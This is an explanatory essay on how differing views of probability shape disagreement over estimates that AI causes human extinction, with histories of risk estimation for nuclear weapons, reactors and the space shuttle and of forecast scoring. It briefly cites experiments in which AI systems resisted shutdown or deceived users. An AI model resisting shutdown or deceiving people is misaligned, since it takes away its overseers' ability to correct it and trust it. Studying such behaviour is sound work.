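# How commitments about method shape disagreement over AI risk probabilities

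## What does it mean to say there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone?

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence have put a number on the chance that it will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. This number is informally called p(doom). The term began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among rationalists, a mostly online community that tries to reason about everyday questions with probabilities. It reached a wider public after a 2023 open letter on the dangers of AI, according to *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay that attacks the practice of giving such numbers.

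Estimates of this risk differ widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and Elon Musk at around 20%. It also lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who gives no figure but thinks doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The investor Marc Andreessen says zero. These people have argued in public for years, so ignorance of each other's arguments probably doesn't explain the spread. One possible explanation is that people disagree about what makes any probability, not just one about AI, worth believing: careful reasoning from the evidence, a record of how often such things have happened, or a forecaster whose past predictions have been accurate.

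The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Coxon's post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger wrote that staff really did believe AI could kill all humans, and added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger also called the current risk low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*), so the 10% is mostly about systems that do not exist yet.

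Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different number a year earlier. Asked on stage for a p(doom), he said "I really hate that term", then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Unlike Hubinger's number, which comes with an event and a deadline, Amodei's has no deadline, and "really, really badly" could cover outcomes well short of extinction. His two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a middling future. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) goes beyond what Amodei said by restating the 25% as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

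Readers interpreted Hubinger's number differently. Axios suggested that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public hears it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety giving the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The subheading of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* compared the figure with a football team's odds of making the playoffs, where the result is known each season. Critics such as Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the number was based on no data.

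Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, gives probably the clearest account of the misunderstanding. A lab employee says there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone. A critic accuses the employee of pretending to have a hard scientific model, and a rationalist replies that a probability only reports what the speaker believes. Valentine has some sympathy for the critic. Most probabilities people see, such as rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, come from established procedures, so listeners assume an expert's probability does too. A client would feel cheated if a financial adviser put the chance of ruin at 0.05% and later admitted to guessing, even if the guess was sincere.

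### A degree of belief

On the degree-of-belief view, also called Bayesian, a probability expresses how confident a person should be given the evidence. The number describes a state of knowledge, so it can apply to a one-off event. Comparing it with a simple game of chance makes it concrete. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains subjective probabilities this way, using coins and dice. By this method, a person who says there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone is about as confident of that as of drawing the red ball, without looking, from an urn with one red ball and nine white ones. In coin flips, 10% falls between the chances of getting three heads in a row (12.5%) and four (6.25%).

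If everyone is alive in 2036, 10% may still have been a sensible figure in 2026, just as drawing a white ball does not show that the urn held no red ones. The figure can be wrong because it conflicts with the speaker's other beliefs. For example, nobody can coherently give extinction a 10% chance within a decade and a 5% chance within a century. It can also be wrong because the speaker has ignored some of the evidence or misjudged its weight. Holders of the view differ on how far the evidence limits which figures are acceptable. Cosmos Institute takes consistency to be the only requirement, and objects that this makes 95% and 50% equally acceptable. Others in the Bayesian tradition think the evidence narrows the reasonable range much further.

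Almost anything can count as evidence on this view, including an argument, a laboratory test or the history of an earlier technology, provided that it is more to be expected if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the adjustment. The probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E equals P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E). Write the same formula for "not H", divide one by the other, and P(E) cancels. What remains is the theorem in odds form:

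posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A person's prior is the probability they give the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The prior odds are calculated from the prior, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

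Suppose an engineer starts with a 20% probability that AI will cause extinction this century, and an economist starts with 0.1%. Both then read about an experiment in which AI systems resisted being shut down, and judge that result five times as probable if AI will cause extinction this century as if it won't. The engineer's prior odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying them by five gives odds of 1.25, or a probability of 1.25 ÷ 2.25, which is about 56%. The economist's prior odds of 1 to 999 become 5 to 999, a probability of about 0.5%.

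Neither has made a mistake. They saw the same evidence and agreed on its strength, but the engineer now thinks extinction is more likely than not, while the economist still thinks it very unlikely. The engineer's odds were about 250 times the economist's before the experiment, and the ratio is the same after it. Further evidence won't change that ratio as long as they agree on how strong each piece is. To reach the engineer's original 20%, the economist would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 250. That would take four independent findings of this strength, since three give only 125 and four give 625. A prior of exactly zero, such as Andreessen's, never changes, because zero times anything is zero.

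People can also disagree about the likelihood ratio. A reader who thinks AI systems are equally likely to resist shutdown in staged tests whether or not a disaster is coming would set the ratio at 1 and leave their probability unchanged. So when two people remain far apart after a long exchange of evidence, it may be because they started from different probabilities or because they read the evidence differently, and we can't tell which from their final numbers alone.

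The method is attractive because it gives people something to act on. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) is far too uncertain to argue for a particular level of risk, but thinks it clearly worthwhile for mathematicians to reduce the probability by 0.1% if they can, because this would save over eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world's population. This calculation works only if a 0.1% difference in the probability of an unprecedented event is meaningful.

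### A frequency

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt found from parish death records that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute uses Graunt's figure as a model of what a probability ought to be. Anyone could repeat his calculation from the same records, and they would have found the error if he had doubled the figure.

A frequency is the number of times an event happened divided by the number of times it could have happened. The cases in the denominator form the reference class, in this instance children born in London. On the frequency view, a probability must be based on observed frequencies, and an estimate is right if it matches the rate in a suitable reference class. "10%" would then mean that about one in ten of the civilisations that built advanced AI died of it, but we have no list of such civilisations. Someone who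 holds the frequency view therefore has no grounds for calling Hubinger's number too high or too low, and can only call it unsupported.

People often loosely call critics of p(doom) "frequentists". In strict frequentist statistics, probability is the share of cases in which an event occurs over a long run of repetitions, so a single unrepeatable event has no probability. That would rule out "the risk is negligible" as well as "the risk is 10%", and few people in the AI debate go that far. Critics usually want either data or a tested model that connects things people can measure to the outcome they fear. Cosmos Institute points to Covid-19, where epidemiologists fed figures on hospital admissions and severity into models they could check against actual deaths. Researchers have measured deceptive behaviour in AI models in the laboratory, but nobody has a tested model for getting from those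 measurements to a probability of extinction.

Risk analysts generally treat frequencies and subjective probabilities as complementary. Wilson and colleagues, summarising the field, apply them to different kinds of uncertainty. Frequencies describe random variation among similar cases, such as how often a diagnostic system errs across many patients. They cannot describe a lack of knowledge about how the world works. For that, risk scientists often suggest subjective probabilities, ideally with a statement of how strong the knowledge behind them is. Under this division, nearly all of the uncertainty about whether AI will cause human extinction is lack of knowledge, which more observation could in principle reduce.

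The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that everyone who assigns probabilities faces the problem of choosing a reference class. Extinction by AI could be classed as a new technology going wrong, a species-level catastrophe, or a change in the nature of intelligence. None of the many new technologies so far has ended humanity, which suggests a tiny probability. Changes in the nature of intelligence are too rare to suggest any particular number. The engineer and the economist in the earlier example may have got their priors from such a choice without noticing they had made it.

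### A track record

Another way to judge a probability is by its source, setting aside the reasoning and data behind it. On the track-record view, a probability deserves trust when its source has scored well on past forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did the most to make this practical. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, summarizes Tetlock's remedy for vague experts as tying the forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford notes that waiting is not wholly satisfactory when the forecast is that all humans will die.

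The simplest check on a forecaster is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives several hundred different events a 17% chance each, roughly 17% of them happen. Calibration is a property of the forecaster's whole record, not of any single forecast. It also doesn't guarantee that forecasts are useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

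Scoring rules reward calibration and informativeness together. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score, in the form used here, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better on both. Here are the scores of two forecasters, one who said 10% and one who said 1%:

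| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |

The choice of scoring rule matters a lot for rare disasters. If the disaster happens, forecasts of 1% and 10% get similarly high Brier penalties, but the logarithmic penalty for 1% is twice the penalty for 10%. A forecast of 0% would get a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic penalty.

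Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 10% and says so can expect a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09. If the same person says 0% to sound reassuring, the expected score is 0.10, which is worse.

On this view, "10%" is trustworthy if it comes from a person or method whose earlier forecasts of 10% came true about a tenth of the time and whose scores beat those of rivals. The extinction forecast itself adds almost nothing to that record, because nobody could score it after extinction, and survival is only weak evidence for a much lower figure over 10%. Suppose someone thinks Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% are equally likely to be the better figure. If humanity survives the decade, the likelihood ratio in the sceptic's favour is 0.999 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11, which raises that person's confidence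 in the sceptic from 50% to about 53%.

How much weight superforecasters' estimates deserve then depends on whether skill at questions that do resolve carries over to one that cannot. Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, and they earned their reputations mostly on questions with short deadlines and plenty of precedents. It is doubtful that their skill carries over even to the nearer subject of recent AI progress, which they underestimated more than AI experts did (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

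### Mixed positions

Everyone in this dispute accepts Bayes' theorem, which follows from the definition of conditional probability. Even a strict frequentist will use it to calculate the probability that a patient who tests positive has a disease, because the prior is the known rate of the disease. The dispute is over whether the theorem should be used with a prior that isn't based on such a rate.

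Few people hold just one view of what such a probability means. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects in one sentence both that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. These objections are separate, because a forecaster could have an excellent record on unprecedented events. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended probabilities that aren't based on frequencies, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, starts from the scored record of AI forecasting systems and asks how much worse they will do on other kinds of question. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, puts the risk at 10% to 20% but has also said that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". He seems to think an estimate can be worth stating even if people shouldn't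 trust it much.

In the September 2026 argument, the high numbers came largely from people comfortable treating probabilities as degrees of belief, and many of the objections came from people who wanted data or a track record. These views about probability may accompany the disagreement about AI without causing it. Bayes' theorem works equally well with a prior of 0.1% or 20%, so being a Bayesian doesn't commit anyone to a high estimate. The two sides may believe different things about how AI will develop and how hard it will be to control. People may also pick up both a number and a philosophy of probability from the community they join, or they may be answering differently worded questions. The gap between experts and superforecasters persisted through months of argument in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which is consistent with any of these explanations.

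If differing views about probability cause the disagreement over AI risk, two people who agree on the facts about AI should still give very different numbers when they disagree about what a probability requires, and adopting a common method should bring their numbers closer together. If those views only accompany the disagreement, people's numbers should depend on what they believe about AI, whichever view of probability they hold.

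## How did engineers put odds on accidents that had never happened?

Decades before anyone asked for a p(doom), engineers and military planners had to estimate the odds that a nuclear weapon would go off by accident, a reactor core would melt or a space shuttle accident would kill the crew, though none of these had happened yet. People disagreed about whether to trust a record without accidents, a calculation from the reliability of individual parts, or the judgement of those who knew the machine. Reactor cores later melted and two shuttles broke up, so we can compare the estimates for reactors and shuttles with what happened.

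### Nuclear weapons

In 1955 the US Army calculated an acceptable probability for an accidental nuclear explosion on American soil. It allowed such explosions to kill about as many Americans a year, on average, as hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes did. This gave 1 in 100,000 a year for a hydrogen bomb and 1 in 125 a year for an atomic bomb. Hellman, in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, discusses these figures without endorsing the assumption behind them. The figures were targets, so they don't show how likely an explosion actually was.

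*On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) examined the actual risk. Fred Iklé wrote it at the RAND Corporation, then an Air Force think tank, with the psychiatrist Gerald Aronson and the statistician Albert Madansky. They could not get a useful estimate by counting accidental nuclear detonations, because there had never been one. Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers, took comfort from that, but there had been serious accidents. In 1950, two bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed, and the conventional explosives in the weapons went off without causing a nuclear explosion.

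Madansky did not take the absence of accidental detonations to mean there was no risk. Suppose crews have handled weapons 10,000 times, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a detonation each time. They would have a 37% chance of seeing no detonations. If they then handle weapons another 100,000 times at the same risk, at least one detonation is almost certain. The Air Force was planning to fly armed bombers more often, so a risk too small to have caused a detonation yet could still matter a great deal.

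Madansky's approach was Bayesian. *A History of Bayes' Theorem*, a summary of Sharon McGrayne's book, lists RAND's work on nuclear accidents among the theorem's notable uses. Anyone who gives an accident a nonzero prior probability can use the theorem to calculate how much a clean record should lower it, and a short record usually lowers it only a little.

Iklé recommended locks on the weapons, and sensors to stop a warhead from firing in the wrong conditions. He recalled in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957, and that a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon. The case for locks did not depend on an exact probability, because a lock costs so little compared with the loss of a city that it is worth fitting if the chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000, and probably also if it is 1 in a million.

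In 1962, *Accidental War*, by Goldstein and Miller, described a continuing disagreement over the record. One group was satisfied that "fail safe" techniques would prevent an unintended detonation, while another pointed to 50 known weapons failures. Both groups knew that none of the failures had caused a nuclear explosion. Despite numerous accidents and close calls, there has still been no accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation (Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes the methods now used to prevent one). That outcome doesn't settle who was right in 1958, because the weapons changed. The risk may always have been tiny, the locks may have worked, or the world may have been lucky. In a 2001 history, released at the request of the National Security Archive, William Stevens, a former official at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the weapons, wrote that the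 risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

### Nuclear reactors

When the US government set out in 1972 to estimate the risk of a reactor meltdown, it too had no accidents to count. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the resulting *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400, in 1975. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the work, which took 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars.

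By then American commercial reactors of the relevant type had run for some 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year) without a core melt. A record with no accidents gives an upper bound on the risk. The usual 95% bound is the highest rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no accidents. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates this bound, so 200 reactor-years give about 1.5% a year, or 1 in 67. The bound needs no prior, which makes it attractive to people who hold the frequency view, but it doesn't rule out any lower rate, such as 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

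Rasmussen's team estimated odds below the bound by breaking the accident into steps. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and works backwards to the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. Engineers often have failure data for pumps and valves. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years and emergency cooling fails one time in 100 when needed, this route melts a core once in 100,000 reactor-years. Adding up the frequencies of all the routes gives the total frequency of core melts.

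The team put the total chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, uncertain by a factor of five in either direction. For the 100 reactors expected by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year, though most melts would kill nobody. The executive summary put the chance of a reactor accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, the same as for a meteor. The NRC publicly endorsed the study as a realistic assessment showing that nuclear power carried very low risks.

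The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the study, and Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about its executive summary. The NRC asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review by a group that included past critics and past defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the use of trees. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated". When a television interviewer asked Lewis whether this meant the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were, he replied, "That's exactly right" (The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*).

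Rasmussen's team produced a precise number from very little data when it estimated the probability that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to shut down a boiling-water reactor. From experience, it put the chance of a single rod failing at 1 in 10,000. If rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a trillion. But a shared defect or event, called a common cause, might make them fail together. If 1% of single failures also involved the other two rods, the chance would be 1 in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two figures, which is 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, some 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". They preferred to give a range when data were this scarce.

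Lewis and colleagues considered subjective probabilities necessary and appropriate, as long as each judgement was clearly labelled and came from people with experience of that kind of event. They pointed out that betting odds at racetracks match the results remarkably well over the long run. They also noted that Rasmussen's team had used judgement for individual steps rather than guessing the overall probability of a core melt. Lewis and colleagues were most worried about steps that nobody had any experience of, such as the bursting of the steel vessel around the core.

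The group disagreed about whether the trees had missed anything important. Some members thought that unidentified accidents would add at most a small multiple to the total, since there had been few signs of them in several hundred reactor-years. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, doubted that analysts of such a complicated machine could ever be highly confident that its risk was well below the limit set by experience. He wasn't proposing a different number, but he thought that past some point the calculation added no confidence beyond what the operating record gave.

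In January 1979 the NRC largely accepted the review. In a statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, it withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it "does not regard as reliable" the study's estimate of overall risk. It let staff keep using trees to compare one accident route with another, but not to estimate absolute probabilities without adequate data. Some in the industry thought the critics had gone too far. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average figure was most likely 12 times too high. But it also estimated that the error bars were 13 times too small, so it agreed with Lewis on the main criticism.

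Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Suppose American reactors had by then run for 500 reactor-years, a round figure. At Rasmussen's central estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt was about 2.5%. At 1 in 4,000, the top of his range, it was about 12%. The accident therefore counted against the central estimate but did not refute the range. It also vindicated part of the analysis, because Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, coolant leaked away, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was neglecting small leaks and human error.

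The review had also urged the NRC to study precursors, events that could have led to a meltdown but did not. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of a broken emergency cooling pump that staff discover only later. The broken pump caused no accident, but the plant was less safe than everyone thought while it was out. An analyst uses the trees to estimate how likely each precursor was to lead to a meltdown, then adds up the results. Ten precursors in 500 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a meltdown, would suggest a rate of one meltdown per 5,000 reactor-years, even if no core had melted.

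In 1982 Joseph Minarick and Christopher Kukielka of Oak Ridge National Laboratory applied this to American reactors from 1969 to 1979. They estimated a rate of severe core damage between about 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year, 34 to 90 times Rasmussen's figure for core melts. A few events accounted for most of this estimate, including Three Mile Island and a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Operators fixed many of the faults afterwards, so the estimate was probably too high for later years. It still depended on judgement about how close each event had come to disaster, but people could now argue about real events.

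Later accidents made it possible to test some estimates directly. Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, found that the worldwide accident record was sufficient to reject the industry's figures with very high confidence, even allowing for changes in safety standards. Raju also found that existing experience was too limited for reliable claims about future reactors, so the record could show that the industry's figures were too low without establishing the correct ones.

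### Probability of frequency

In 1981, Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who worked on reactor risk, proposed a way to combine the two views. They defined a risk by what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They expressed the likelihood as a "probability of frequency", where the frequency is how often the accident would happen over many trials and the probability is how confident the analyst is about that frequency.

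For a reactor, this replaces the single figure of 1 in 20,000 with a curve. An analyst might be 5% sure that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, 50% sure it is below 1 in 20,000, and 95% sure it is below 1 in 4,000, which roughly matches Rasmussen's central figure and his factor of five. The curve describes a real rate that more years of operation would measure, as the frequency view wants, and it also lets someone who holds the degree-of-belief view express uncertainty about that rate before the data arrive and update the curve when they do. *A Bayesian Escalation Model to Predict Nuclear Accidents and Risk* (1990) does this, starting from engineers' judgements about core melts and revising them with accident data.

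The curve also shows why Lewis's complaint about narrow error bounds mattered. Rasmussen's team almost everywhere used a lognormal curve, which is bell-shaped when the rates are plotted on a logarithmic scale. The high rates in the tail of this curve pull the average above the midpoint. With a midpoint of 1 in 20,000 and a factor of five, the average rate is about 1 in 12,000. If the factor is 30 and the midpoint stays the same, the average rises to about 1 in 2,400. An analyst who admits to being less certain should therefore expect more meltdowns, even though the central estimate has not changed.

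Two people can give the same probability of disaster for next year and still disagree widely about the next 50 years. Suppose one is sure that a technology carries a 1% risk of disaster every year. The other thinks there is a 90% chance that it carries no risk and a 10% chance that it carries a 10% risk every year. Both give 1% for the first year. Over 50 years, the first person puts the probability of a disaster at about 39%, and the second at about 10%. After ten safe years, the first would still give 1% for the following year, while the second would give less than 0.4%.

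This settled the dispute only in part. A strict frequentist can still ask where the first curve came from. Kaplan and Garrick also allowed the repeated trials to be imaginary, which matters little for reactors, since there are hundreds of them, but a great deal for an event that can happen only once. The "frequency" of extinction by AI would be the share of imagined Earths on which it happens, and someone who distrusts a bare degree of belief has little reason to trust a degree of belief about that share.

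### The space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among NASA managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

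The higher estimates were based on past failures. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, because the total included early flights of new designs. He thought special care might bring the risk below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable. Each shuttle used two such rockets as boosters, which doubled the risk. In 1983, three years before the accident, Teledyne Energy Systems reviewed the boosters for the Air Force and put the chance of a booster failure at about 1 in 35. It based this estimate on engineering judgement and a record of 32 failures in 1,902 launches of solid rocket motors.

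NASA officials replied that those rockets had not carried people. Because the shuttle did, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials said they used engineering judgement rather than numerical probability, but the engineers themselves thought failure was more likely. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure for the main engines, while their managers said 1 in 100,000. The manufacturer's engineers said 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100.

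The people who counted past failures gave the higher numbers here, and the managers who preferred judgement gave the lowest. At RAND, by contrast, counting had given zero and Madansky's Bayesian reasoning had given something higher. Preferring one kind of evidence can therefore raise or lower an estimate, depending on which cases a person counts and what they believed beforehand.

Suppose we had only the shuttle's record before Challenger, 24 flights without a loss. The 95% upper bound on the chance of losing a flight is the value of p for which (1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05, or about 11.7%. Laplace's rule gives a single estimate instead. After n trials with k failures, it puts the chance of failure on the next trial at (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which is 1 in 26 after 24 safe flights. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if every failure rate between 0 and 100% seemed equally likely at the start. That assumption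 is hard to defend for a machine built by competent engineers, since it implies a 50% chance of losing the first flight.

A manager with a prior fixed near 1 in 100,000 would draw a very different conclusion. We could represent that prior as a record of 100,000 earlier flights with one loss. The table shows how the estimates change as the record grows. The shuttle's second loss was Columbia in 2003, and the shuttle retired in 2011 after 135 flights.

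| Method | After 24 flights, no losses | After 25 flights, 1 loss | After 135 flights, 2 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 68 |
| Laplace's rule | 1 in 26 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 46 |
| Prior fixed near 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,024 | about 1 in 50,000 | about 1 in 33,000 |

The fixed prior hardly moves, even after two disasters. If the true rate were the managers' 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would be less than one in a million. At the engineers' 1 in 100, it would be about 39%, so their figure fits the final record far better. The fit is partly luck, because the risk was not constant and the booster statistics did not cover every way to lose a shuttle. NASA redesigned the boosters after Challenger, and Columbia broke up on its return to Earth after foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing.

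Bayesian reasoning allows more room for doubt than the fixed prior in the table. Suppose an observer is 99% confident in the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 but leaves a 1% chance that the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 is right. The first 24 flights barely change the observer's view, because a clean record is only 1.27 times as likely on the managers' figure as on the engineers'. After the loss on flight 25, the full record is 786 times as likely on the engineers' figure. Because the observer had not ruled that figure out, confidence in it can rise from 1% to about 89%.

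NASA could have learned this without a disaster. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. Because the erosion reached only a third of the depth that would make a ring fail, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it should easily bear, the design has failed. Officials treated each successful flight with damaged seals as evidence of safety, when it was closer to a precursor of an accident.

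### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some of these difficulties also apply to AI. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence against a risk that may come from future systems, just as 24 safe flights did little to show whether the odds of an accident were 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Any list of ways AI could cause a catastrophe may be incomplete, as von Hippel feared for reactors. Analysts may be able to say which dangers deserve attention first without being able to defend an overall probability, which is roughly the position the NRC reached in 1979.

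Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend applying the engineers' methods to AI, using fault trees, event trees and structured expert judgement to trace how a system could lead to harm. They argue that developers mostly measure what their models can do, which is only one input to an estimate of risk. They also explain why risk is harder to model for AI than it was for reactors. Engineers designed reactors from parts whose functions they understood, whereas developers "grow" a modern AI model by fitting billions or trillions of numbers to data, and cannot list its parts and say what each one does. Laboratory tests also may not show how the model will behave elsewhere.

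People faced a similar problem when they tried to calculate the risk of nuclear war. Hellman explains that the component-based method does not transfer easily to deterrence, because an international crisis is rarely as clear-cut as a pump working or failing. AI risk also depends partly on how people respond, including developers, governments and anyone trying to misuse the technology.

AI systems also change much faster than reactors. Even for reactors, Rasmussen's team warned against multiplying its per-reactor figure by the 1,000 reactors then imagined for the year 2000, because later designs would differ from those it had analysed. The team expected the newer designs to be safer. A new AI model can be better tested than the last one and also more capable of causing harm, so nobody can assume that the risk per system will fall.

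People use AI systems constantly, so developers can measure ordinary failures far more precisely than NASA could from 24 shuttle flights. They can also count how often a model deceives its users or resists shutdown in tests. But to turn these counts into a probability of extinction, an analyst would need to know how often such incidents would lead to catastrophe if nobody intervened. Engineers could estimate this for a reactor from the pumps and valves that still worked, but for AI it is what people with high and low estimates disagree about.

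## How did experts come to be scored, and who objected?

Meteorologists began scoring probabilities long before most other professions, in large part because they find out the next day whether an estimate was any good, while a reactor engineer may wait decades.

### Rain

By 1950, meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. One reason, according to Brier (1950) in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was that forecasters learned to game the scoring, often finding it easier to work out which forecast would score well than what the weather would do. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted them to state probabilities and proposed the proper scoring rule now named after him. His original version adds the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice those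 from the version in the earlier table.

Brier tried the score on ten real forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19. Someone who couldn't tell wet days from dry ones could have said 30% every time and scored a worse 0.42, so the forecaster clearly had some skill. In a larger set of 85 forecasts, it rained only about half the time when forecasters put the chance at 80% or more. Some forecasters disliked the score. Brier thought this was mostly because they misunderstood it or were disillusioned to find how rarely they could predict rain with confidence.

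The National Weather Service, the Bureau's successor, began routinely including the chance of rain in its forecasts nationwide in 1965. The psychologist and meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler studied how well forecasters estimated probabilities. In experiments they describe in *Subjective probability forecasting experiments in meteorology*, forecasters in St. Louis tried to estimate how the chance of rain varied across their area. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature.

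Weather forecasts should satisfy almost anyone. A forecaster looks at the evidence and forms a degree of belief, which anyone can compare with how often it rains, and within a few months the forecaster has a track record. This works because there are thousands of similar days and the answer comes quickly. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, rank weather forecasters alongside bridge players among the best-calibrated professionals studied, but add that the forecasters' accuracy fades when they look more than a few days ahead.

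### Politics

When Philip Tetlock proposed to score political experts in the same way, some reviewers told him he could hardly have picked a more subjective topic. Tetlock partly agrees in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Whether Truman was right to drop the atomic bomb depends on how soon Japan would otherwise have surrendered, which nobody can check, and on how to weigh different people's lives. Tetlock therefore asked many experts many questions with checkable answers. Some questions would be unfair to some experts, but he expected the unfairness to average out.

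Tetlock recruited 284 experts, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and collected about 29,000 predictions. Most were for one, three or five years ahead. He had to promise wary professionals anonymity to get them to take part, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014).

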